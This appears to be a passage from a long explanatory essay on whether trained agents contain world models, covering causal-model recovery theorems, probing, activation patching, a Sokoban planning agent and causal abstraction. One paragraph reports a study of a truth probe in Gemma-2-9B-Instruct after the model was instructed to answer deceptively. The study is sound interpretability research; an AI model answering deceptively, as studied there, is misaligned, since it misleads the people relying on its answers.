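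If the doctor gives vaccinated patients the antiviral, and always makes the best choice, then p must be at least one half. To find out more, the experimenter mixes in patients whose condition is certain. With probability q, the patient comes from a vaccinated group. Otherwise, the patient comes from a group whose infections the experimenter has set to bacterial, which is easy in a simulation. The doctor knows q. The antiviral then works with probability qp and the antibiotic with probability 1 − qp, and the two are equally good when

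p = 1/(2q).

As q rises from 0 to 1, the doctor switches from the antibiotic to the antiviral at this point. A switch at q = 0.625 implies that p = 0.8. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with unvaccinated patients. If the doctor switches at q = 0.833, the probability of a viral infection without the vaccine is 0.6. The two probabilities differ, so the experimenter can infer from the doctor's choices alone that the causal graph has an arrow from the vaccine to the kind of infection.

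Richens and Everitt apply the same method to one variable after another, starting with the direct causes of the agent's utility and working backwards. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every intervention, an experimenter can use its choices to recover the whole causal graph upstream of the utility, with all its probabilities. This includes variables that the agent never observes. An approximate model can still be recovered if the agent isn't optimal but its regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best policy's, is never more than δ. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and the weakest arrows may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also recovered models this way in simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. They prove the converse too, that an agent with an accurate enough causal model can always work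 out a policy with low regret.

### What the experimenter tells the agent

In all these tests, the agent knows which intervention is in force. Formally, its policy is π(d | o, σ), where d is the decision, o is what the agent observes and σ is a description of the intervention. The doctor knows that patients have had the vaccine but hasn't been told how it affects infections. The doctor has to supply that effect, so we can infer it from the doctor's choices.

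This matches the freeze-and-inform protocol, in which the robot's weights stay fixed and it is told of the change. Richens and Everitt argue that announcing the change makes their result stronger. An agent that can cope with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the notice, so whatever it must know to handle announced changes, it must also know to handle unannounced ones. But a robot that responds perfectly to an announced cut in its wire may have no way to detect a hidden one.

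The theorem assumes that the agent is given notice of changes and also that it can cope with a very large set of them. The experimenter may set any variable in the environment to a constant, shift it or flip it, mix such changes in any proportions, and hide some of the agent's observations. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes will reveal a less complete model. The theorem also has exceptions in a few finely balanced environments. For example, if a variable affects how much an outcome varies but not its average, it never changes the best choice.

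The best choice must also depend on the environment. Suppose pressing the switch gave the robot a bonus of 0.1 instead of a penalty of 0.1. The robot should then press the switch regardless of what has happened to the wire, and the reflex that stores only a probability of pressing would have almost no regret after any edit. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks by assumption.

The experimenter must also know the agent's utility because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a model with a goal. A robot that presses the switch may want to make a delivery and expect the switch to open the door, or it may want coins and expect the switch to pay them out.

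The assumption that fits the robot worst is that the agent's decision must not affect any environment variable on which the utility depends. The doctor's case meets this assumption because a prescription doesn't change which infection the patient came in with, but the robot's doesn't, because a press changes the door. So the theorem, as proved, doesn't cover the dependency in question. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

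The theorem as it stands partly covers the robot if we treat the wire as part of the environment and the result of a press as part of the utility. Suppose the experimenter announces that the wire works with probability a, and let d be the chance that the door is open without a press. Pressing has an advantage of a(1 − d) − 0.1, so the best policy starts to press once a exceeds 0.1/(1 − d). If the robot starts pressing at a = 0.2, then d = 0.5. We can therefore infer from its choices how often doors are open without a press, but not what a press does through a working wire, because the experimenter had to write that into the utility at the start.

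### Betting on what an action will do

The theorem about new goals does cover the effects of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment unchanged and varies the agent's goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

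A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the switch, pressing it and then finding the door open. It can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to succeed, so the robot's choice carries information about the environment. The proof makes the two alternatives incompatible so that the choice can be used to measure the environment.

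Suppose the delivery robot's switch is faulty and opens the door only 80% of the time, and the door closes again after each attempt. The experimenter sets a goal with 20 presses and two ways to succeed. Before the presses, the robot raises its left arm, and succeeds if the door opens at most k times, or its right arm, and succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The chance of at most 15 openings is 0.37, so for k = 15 the robot should raise its right arm. The chance of at most 16 is 0.59, so for k = 16 it should raise its left. The experimenter increases k from 0, finds that the robot switches to its left arm at k = 16, and estimates the probability as (16 − ½)/20 = 0.775. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

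Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If this holds for all goals with up to n sub-goals in a sequence, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.02, the error is at most about 0.10. Longer sequences reduce it, even for agents that usually fail. An agent with δ = 0.9 may reach its goals only a tenth as often as the best agent could, but with n = 491 the bound is again about 0.10. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. With the original n and δ, a transition with a probability of 0.01 has an error bound of about 0.02, so the agent need not distinguish it from an impossible one.

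The length of the sequences matters because a single attempt requires little knowledge. A robot that only wants the door open at the next moment must know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that action is to work. If doing nothing works half the time, the robot should press whether pressing works 60% of the time or always. Richens and colleagues prove this in general for short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even an optimal policy for such an agent places no limits on the transition probabilities, so the agent does not need a world model in their sense.

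### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

The proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. An agent may choose at random if δ is below one half. The limit is there because a coin flip between the two sides of every bet already gives at least half the best possible chance of success, and reveals nothing. With n as the number of attempts in a bet, and L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)], the error is at most

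√[2P(1 − P)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n.

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.02 and 50 attempts, this is about 0.11.

The result for agents that can't see the true state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because these goals have no deadline. After placing its bet, the agent can act at random and will eventually take the right action in the right state often enough, perhaps without noticing. Its only real decision is the bet, which requires the relevant probability and some arithmetic. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead of the underlying states, and that it might also fail if taking longer is penalized.

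So the theorem requires less of an agent than the phrase "general agent" suggests. An agent could bet accurately on how often presses open the door and still not know how to reach the switch, as long as it had enough time to find it by wandering. A practical test would need deadlines to show that the agent can use its knowledge to reach a goal.

### An experiment with a known model

Richens and colleagues tried their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length, and then tested them with simpler bets that compare a run of successes with a run of failures. For example, if a press opens the door 80% of the time, seven openings in a row (a chance of 0.21) are slightly more likely than one failure (0.20), but eight in a row (0.17) are less likely. An agent that prefers to bet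 on seven openings over one failure, but on one failure over eight openings, behaves as if the probability were between 0.796 and 0.812.

The average error in the recovered probabilities depended on both the amount of training and the greatest depth of the goals, meaning the number of sub-goals in a sequence:

| Training steps | Depth up to 10 | Depth up to 50 | Depth up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
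| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the best-trained agents but barely reduced it for those trained on 500 steps. This makes sense, since testing an agent on deeper goals can't recover knowledge it never acquired. The method also worked outside the theorem's conditions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless, but the recovered models were still accurate when the agents did well on average.

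However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and planned with the estimates, although the extraction method used only the agents' choices. The experiment confirms that the questions can retrieve a model the experimenters knew was there, but not that a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning contains one. For that claim, Richens and colleagues rely on the theorem, which applies to any agent that performs well enough, however it was built.

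### Why new environments take more knowledge than new goals

The two theorems recover different kinds of model. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp and opens a door at the same moment. In one building, the lamp triggers a light sensor that opens the door, while in another, the moving door switches on the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same in both buildings, because the lamp is on and the door is open after a press. A robot can therefore pursue any goal about lamps and doors in the same way in either building, without knowing which one it is in.

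If somebody removes the bulb, a press still opens the door in the building where the door controls the lamp, but not in the building where the lamp controls the door. To choose well after this change, the robot has to know which causes the other. Richens and colleagues use a case of this form, with two variables that change together, to argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. The transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they describe what each action leads to, but they don't determine how variables affect one another within a single step.

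The robot's success at new goals could show that its policy encodes the effect of a press on the door, but not that it encodes the wiring that produces this effect. To test whether the policy encodes the wiring, an experimenter has to change the wiring and tell the robot what has changed.

### A model in the policy or a model in use

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they note that this does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, and they draw no deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. Levine similarly notes that the earlier theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the recovered model internally at all.

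The extraction method reads only first moves, so it would recover an accurate model even from a lookup table that stored the right first move for every question. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so if the experimenter asks 50 questions about each one, the table would need 100,000 entries. No entry predicts anything, and changing one would affect the answer to only one question. On the tacit view of representation, the table as a whole still encodes the environment, but it fails any test that requires a separable estimate of what an action does.

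Training on the test questions could produce such a table one reward at a time, just as training produced the robot's reflex. The theorem has no condition about which goals the agent has met before, and its proof needs good performance on only a small set of goals. But Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a network of realistic size that succeeds at goals drawn at random from the full set can't have memorised them all. It must be computing its answers from something more compact. This counting argument is not part of either theorem, but it is the better reason to take success at new goals as evidence against habit. It also implies that an experimenter should keep the test goals out of the training data.

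Richens and colleagues suggest getting closer to the agent's own model by assuming that it has one and acts almost optimally according to it. Under that assumption, the same questions recover the model, including its mistakes. But an experimenter with an unknown policy wants to show that the agent has a model, so assuming one is circular. They raise a similar worry about circularity in experiments that intervene on a network's activations.

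### Policies outside the theorems

Both theorems apply only to agents that perform well across many changes, so the switch robot's reflex is not a counterexample, even though it is optimal in its building and has no model of the door. The robot presses the switch even when the experimenter asks it to keep the door shut or announces that the wire is cut, so it doesn't meet the theorems' condition.

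The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, illustrates why the range of tasks matters. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as orderly as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which could be a constant such as "always press". On their reading, the theorem doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although many people cite it as proof of this.

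Failure at new goals doesn't prove that a policy lacks a model, either. The reflex with idle forecasts fails just as badly as the plain reflex, even though part of its network predicts the door correctly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have learned how its environment works but plan badly, and that their method could then miss knowledge that a probe of its activations would find.

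### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

Most trained systems fall between pure reflexes and agents that cope with everything, and observers have usually watched them in only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what such observations reveal about an agent's choices in other environments. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility using a causal model that correctly predicts the results of each decision in the original environment. Even under these generous assumptions, the observer often can't predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

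In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the improved level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree about everything an observer could see before the second drug, including how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. The chances of recovery follow from their equations:

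| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, one model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, the other model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with either model gives treatment 1 to the original patients. After the second drug, treatment 1 is still better under one model, but treatment 0 is better under the other. The models differ because patients' unobserved traits affect both blood pressure and recovery, and the original data don't show how a patient would have done with a different blood pressure.

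Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. Prediction is generally easier if the intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common, and if the observer has seen the agent act competently in several environments. This fits the theorem about altered dependencies, in which only one model is consistent with competent behaviour after every intervention. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, no record of its earlier behaviour can rule out any decision. An experimenter who tells the robot only that "something about the door is different" therefore can't treat either response as a failure to use its model, so the notice has to specify the change.

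### Recovering a model that may be wrong

Both Richens theorems recover the true environment, within some error, because they assume an agent that succeeds in it, so they are poor at finding false models. A robot that wrongly expects a switch to work will perform badly with it, so the theorems don't apply to that robot. Yet its false expectation would be good evidence that it represents what pressing the switch does.

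*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts instead from a decision maker's preferences over interventions, and doesn't require success. The interventions can set one or more variables, or be conditional, such as "if this holds, do A, otherwise do B". Beliefs about causes show up as indifference between interventions. Suppose a robot is indifferent between pressing a switch and pressing it while somebody also holds the door open. We would expect this if the robot believes that pressing the switch opens the door anyway. It could show the same indifference in a building where the switch's wire is dead, and its preferences would then reveal a false belief.

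Halpern and Piermont prove that a decision maker behaves as if it were maximising expected utility according to some causal model exactly when its preferences meet five conditions. One is a general requirement that its rankings be consistent with each other. The others require that the decision maker has no doubt about the causal equations, that every intervention gives each variable a definite value, that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and that the causal links contain no loops.

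The preferences may fit several causal models. If the robot doesn't care whether a bell rings, it will be indifferent to any intervention on the bell, whether or not it believes that the switch rings it. The model is unique only under the stronger condition that exactly one value of each variable passes the indifference test.

Richens and colleagues object that such theorems describe a decision maker without showing that it has learned anything. An earlier theorem of the same type could assign beliefs and a utility even to a policy that picks actions at random. Such a test is also hard to run on the robot, because a frozen policy outputs actions, not rankings of interventions. The experimenter has to offer it choices between interventions in a form it can process, which isn't possible with the plain reflex.

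### Tests after unrewarded exploration

The theorems don't provide a way to test a system that has learned about a new environment but hasn't practised any tasks there. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) proposes a protocol for this called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment without any reward, then takes a scored test in a different but related environment, without knowing the tasks in advance. The protocol makes no assumptions about how the agent stores what it has learned, so the same test works for people and machines.

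Their version of the test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks of three kinds. In some tasks the agent fills in a hidden part of what happened, in others it plans a way to reach a goal, and the rest concern changes to the world's rules. The researchers compared 517 people with three leading AI models of the time, and the people did better. More computing power helped the models in only some environments. Models have advanced a great deal since 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the design is still useful.

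The unrewarded exploration serves the same purpose as the separate training phases in the devaluation experiments on rats. No reward has strengthened a particular response in the new world, so a learned response to that world can't explain success there. General habits from earlier training, such as trying every object once, could still help with some tasks. The kinds of task also test different claims about representation. A policy with idle forecasts could fill in the hidden events if it could report its forecasts, but it would fail at planning, where the forecasts have to guide its actions.

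## What does finding the variable inside the network prove?

An experimenter with access to a network's activations can look for a forecast directly instead of inferring it from choices. Finding the forecast shows that it is present but not that the policy uses it, since the reflex with idle forecasts also contains a correct one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a wide range of information in networks' activations. They add that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

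### How to train a probe, and what to compare it with

Suppose the robot works in many buildings, and in some of them the switch's cable is visibly cut. The experimenter wants to know whether the network holds information about whether pressing the switch would open the door. They record the activations just before each choice and label each record by pressing the switch themselves and seeing whether the door opens.

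A linear probe learns a list of weights w for each label and gives that label the score w · g, where g is the list of activations. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If there are two activations, 0.8 and −0.2, and the weights are (2, 1) for "would open" and (−1, 0.5) for "would not open", the scores are 1.4 and −0.9. The probe then gives "would open" a probability of about 0.91. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels more probable, while the network does not change. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new records.

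A probe's high accuracy may have little to do with what the network has learned. If the wire works in 95% of the buildings, a probe can ignore the activations and score 95% by always answering that it works. The probe may also have learned for itself that severed cables go with dead switches. To check this, the experimenter should train a second probe on the raw camera images. If the second probe is equally accurate, the first probe's success isn't evidence that the network learned the connection.

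To test for memorisation, the experimenter gives each building a random label and uses it for every record from that building. A probe that predicts these labels well on new records must have memorised the buildings, and it might have predicted the real labels in the same way.

The experimenter should also probe an untrained network, which has learned nothing about switches but still passes on its input in a scrambled form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random weights almost surely gives each input its own pattern of activations. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover anything that the input determines. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network than on the untrained one is evidence of learning.

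### When the probe reads something else

A probe can pass all these comparisons and still read a different variable from the one it is meant to read, if the two usually go together. For example, language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe that predicts the answer partway through may only be reading the word the model is about to write, rather than a decision it has already made.

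They trained the same kind of probe on two targets at the same places in the text: the candidate that the model would name next, and its final answer. In the main test, on synthetic puzzles, the next candidate was always wrong and the model had not yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. The probe's accuracy on the final answer rose just before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion, from 18.2% sixteen tokens (words or pieces of words) before to 85.7% one token before.

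When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, they found the opposite, with the final answer much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe had all changed, so they couldn't tell which change reversed the order.

The same mistake is possible with the robot. If it presses when the wire works and doesn't press when the wire is dead, a probe for "a press would open the door" may instead be detecting that the robot is about to press. The experimenter needs scenes in which these two variables differ, such as one where the wire works but the penalty for pressing is high enough that the robot doesn't press.

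A failed probe doesn't prove that the network lacks the variable either. Han and colleagues tested their probe by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, and the probe recovered it at a tenth of its full strength. The probe could therefore find a signal of that form, but the network might store the answer in another form. In a later comparison, their probe for the next candidate didn't train reliably, and they drew no conclusion from its failure.

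### Information a network holds and information it uses

Researchers change a network's activations and watch its output to find out whether it uses what a probe can read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared evidence from probing and from these interventions in a vision model that had reached 100% accuracy at counting black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. One extra token, the summary token, collects information from the whole image, and the model uses it to produce its answer.

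Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They ran the model on an image with two shapes, then on the same image with one shape removed. During the second run, they replaced one token's activation at one layer with that token's activation from the first run and let the model finish. If the answer changed from 1 to 2, the token affected the count.

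In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with more than 90% accuracy, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, the shape tokens gave the probe only weak information about the count, yet patching a shape that was present in both images changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe could read the count from the shape tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect.

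Huang and Chang tentatively attribute this to how information moves through the model. In the middle layers the summary token is still receiving information from the shapes, so later layers may overwrite a patch to it. By the final layers the transfer has finished, so changes to the shapes come too late to affect the answer. On this account, information that is unused at one place and layer may still matter elsewhere. The weak probe results for the middle layers are also consistent with the patching results, where the answer moved towards the other image's count but often didn't reach it. In one image with three shapes, patching the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, all in a single trained model.

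Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found readable information with no detectable effect in a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, a slow high-level one and a fast low-level one. On Sudoku, probes could tell from the high-level state whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule, with accuracies of 88.3%, 87.8% and 87.5%. Rodrigues and Kang then deleted the direction that a probe had found. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edit replaces the state z with

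z − (z · ŵ)ŵ,

which leaves nothing for that probe to read. The network did about as well as when they deleted a random direction. By contrast, setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step reduced the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku performance by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40, a difference well within chance. They concluded that the original network spreads its computation widely, but noted that activity may be the wrong way to rank features.

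However, deleting one direction is a weak test of whether the network uses information about broken rules. The high-level state has 512 dimensions, and the network may hold the same information along many of them. Harding's criterion of use requires an edit that works against every plausible way the network might read the information, and deleting one direction may not do that. The Sudoku result shows that the probe's direction isn't special to the network, but the network may still use information about broken rules to solve Sudoku.

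The maze task shows a clearer mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects the output. Probes predicted whether the network's solution was a valid path about equally well from the high-level state (95.7%) and the low-level state (92.1%). But from the fourth step onwards, replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze reduced the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

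A network may still use some of the information a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched that direction and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer in 13% of cases, and removing 54 reversed it in 27%. Removing 16 features that mattered mainly to the probe reversed it in 6% of cases, and removing random features reversed it in 1%.

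The shared features had an advantage because Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. When they tested on statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%. But the features that mattered mainly to the probe changed its reading much more than the shared ones did, so an experimenter who judged an edit by its effect on a probe would have picked the wrong features.

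### An agent that plans in Sokoban

All these networks learned from examples with correct answers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so its results are the closest to the robot's case. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the agent updates these numbers three times before each move. Agents of this design had already behaved as if they planned, solving more levels when they had extra time to compute.

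Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first looked for two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

- The agent's approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
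- The box's push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

The labels depend on the agent's later behaviour, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after watching a whole episode. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe used only the 32 numbers for one square, so it had 160 weights across the five labels. Most squares had the label "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore scored the probes with macro F1, which counts all five labels equally.

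Probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than baseline probes on the raw observation. Giving the probes a 3 × 3 patch of squares instead of one square improved the baseline a lot but hardly helped the probes on the activations. The agent therefore seems to store its plan for each square at that square's position in the network.

The baseline rules out the possibility that a linear probe gets its answers from the contents of the square alone. An untrained network would be a more demanding baseline, because it would also mix in information from neighbouring squares. But a linear probe with 160 weights has little capacity to work out a route across the board by itself. Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through its first 50 million steps of training and found that the plans became more readable as it learned, which random weights can't explain.

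Next, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra updates. The probes' scores rose over these updates. This might only mean the agent was settling on a decision, because the score compares the decoded plan with what the agent later did, not with the best solution. But across versions of the agent saved during training, the better the probes could read the plans, the more additional levels the agent solved when it had time to think.

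Pictures of the decoded plans suggest that the agent was searching. It extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the place where it needed to stand next. After a few more updates, it had replaced this plan with a longer route that worked.

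### Steering the agent with its own plans

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push the last box to its target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

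The intervention reused the probes' weights. To make the agent represent a square as having a certain label, the researchers added that label's weight vector to the 32 numbers for the square. They added "never" along the short route at every step, and added the direction of the long route at its first square until the agent had made that move. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates averaged over five sets of vectors, with standard deviations in brackets:

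| Route and layer | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, layer 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) |
| Agent's path, layer 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) |
| Agent's path, layer 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) |
| Box's path, layer 1 | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| Box's path, layer 2 | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| Box's path, layer 3 | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

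The random vectors are surprisingly effective, and their results vary widely. For the agent's path at layer 3, the average is 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. The random vectors probably work this well because each level offers only two routes. Almost any disturbance that turns the agent away from the short route will send it along the long one, even if the disturbance doesn't represent "never" in the network.

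Disruption can't explain the whole result, because the trained vectors succeeded consistently and the random ones didn't. The evidence is weaker for the box's path at layer 1, where the trained vectors' success rate is less than two standard deviations above the random average. At layer 3, the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%. Bush and colleagues also used their vectors to encourage the best behaviour in levels that the agent couldn't normally solve, and report that the results again supported their view. These levels are a useful test because a random disturbance is unlikely to solve a puzzle.

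In the examples shown, the intervention also changed the decoded plan for the rest of the route. The added vectors therefore seem to work by changing the plan, not just by directly changing the next move.

### From a represented plan to a represented dependency

This is good evidence that a policy trained only on reward can contain a plan and act on it. But representing a plan is different from representing a causal dependency. In Sokoban, the dependency is that moving into a box pushes it one square if the square on the far side is free. The two probed concepts describe what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result, but not what would happen if the agent did something else.

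The corridor example comes closer, because the plan changed in a way that fits the consequences of the bad push. The agent may have predicted that the box would block its way. Or it may have learned from many failed levels that boxes in narrow corridors are a bad sign, without predicting what this box would do. The pictures fit both explanations, and Bush and colleagues present them as suggestive.

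A probe also can't show whether the network represents the rule for pushing, because that rule never varies in Sokoban. The rule may be built into the weights that extend a route from one square to the next, with no activation that stands for it. That would be enough to count as representing the rule on the tacit view, but the separable view would also require evidence that the rule can change on its own.

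Bush and colleagues tested some levels in which walls appeared or vanished partway through, and the decoded plans changed to suit the new layout. These edits change where a box can go but not what a push does, and the agent had already experienced many layouts in training. A more direct experiment would teach the agent, away from any puzzle, that boxes of a certain colour never move. If the agent then stopped planning routes for such boxes the first time it met them in a puzzle, the plan would depend on information about what a push does to that kind of box. Another experiment could insert an impossible push into the plan and check whether later updates remove it.

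### Matching a network to an algorithm

The edits so far test one variable at a time, whereas causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesis about how a network computes its output. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a family of definitions of when two causal models are equivalent, where one model is the network and the other is a proposed algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or neither does. A simple algorithm records whether the first pair matches in an intermediate variable B₁ and whether the second matches in another, B₂, then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

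To test whether a network works this way, the experimenter uses an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have for a different input. Suppose the first input is two circles followed by a star and a moon, so B₁ is "match", B₂ is "no match", and the answer is no. The second input ends with two squares, so its B₂ is "match". Copying this value of B₂ into the algorithm's run on the first input changes the answer to yes, even though the star and the moon are still different. If some of the network's activations have the same role as B₂, copying them from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to yes. The network's interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

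The general condition is that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. The equation holds if intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

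The translation is easy in a network that Geiger and colleagues describe. Two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ stand for the pictures in the first pair. Both units are zero if the pictures match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so B₁ is "match" when the units are equal. The translation is rarely this easy in trained networks. Researchers who trained a network on this task couldn't find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂, but they found the variables after rotating the activations, which replaces single neurons with weighted combinations of them.

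The rotation comes from a method called distributed alignment search. The method rotates the activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers between two runs, rotates back and lets the network finish. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

A similar test works for the robot's comparing policy. Suppose the experimenter takes the robot's forecast of what a press will do in a scene with a dead wire, and copies it into a scene with a working wire and a closed door. The robot should then stop pressing, even though it still sees an intact wire. The swap edits the dependency itself, because it doesn't change the penalty or the door's current state.

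### Flexible mappings fit untrained networks

The test depends on which translations the experimenter allows. Sutter and colleagues prove that if translations can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. Each layer has to preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every output, and the network has to be large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit. Roughly speaking, the activations then identify the inputs, so a complex enough translation can itself work out what the algorithm would answer after a swap and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

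Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, networks with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of interchange interventions, although they had learned no language. In a model with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

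In the task with two pairs of pictures, linear translations found two of the proposed algorithms much less easily in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible, non-linear translations found them just as easily in the third layer. An experimenter's conclusion about where the network keeps its variables would therefore have depended on the type of translation used.

Limiting translations to linear ones avoids these results, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. The limit rests on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and some small networks don't. Without that assumption, they argue, we have no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

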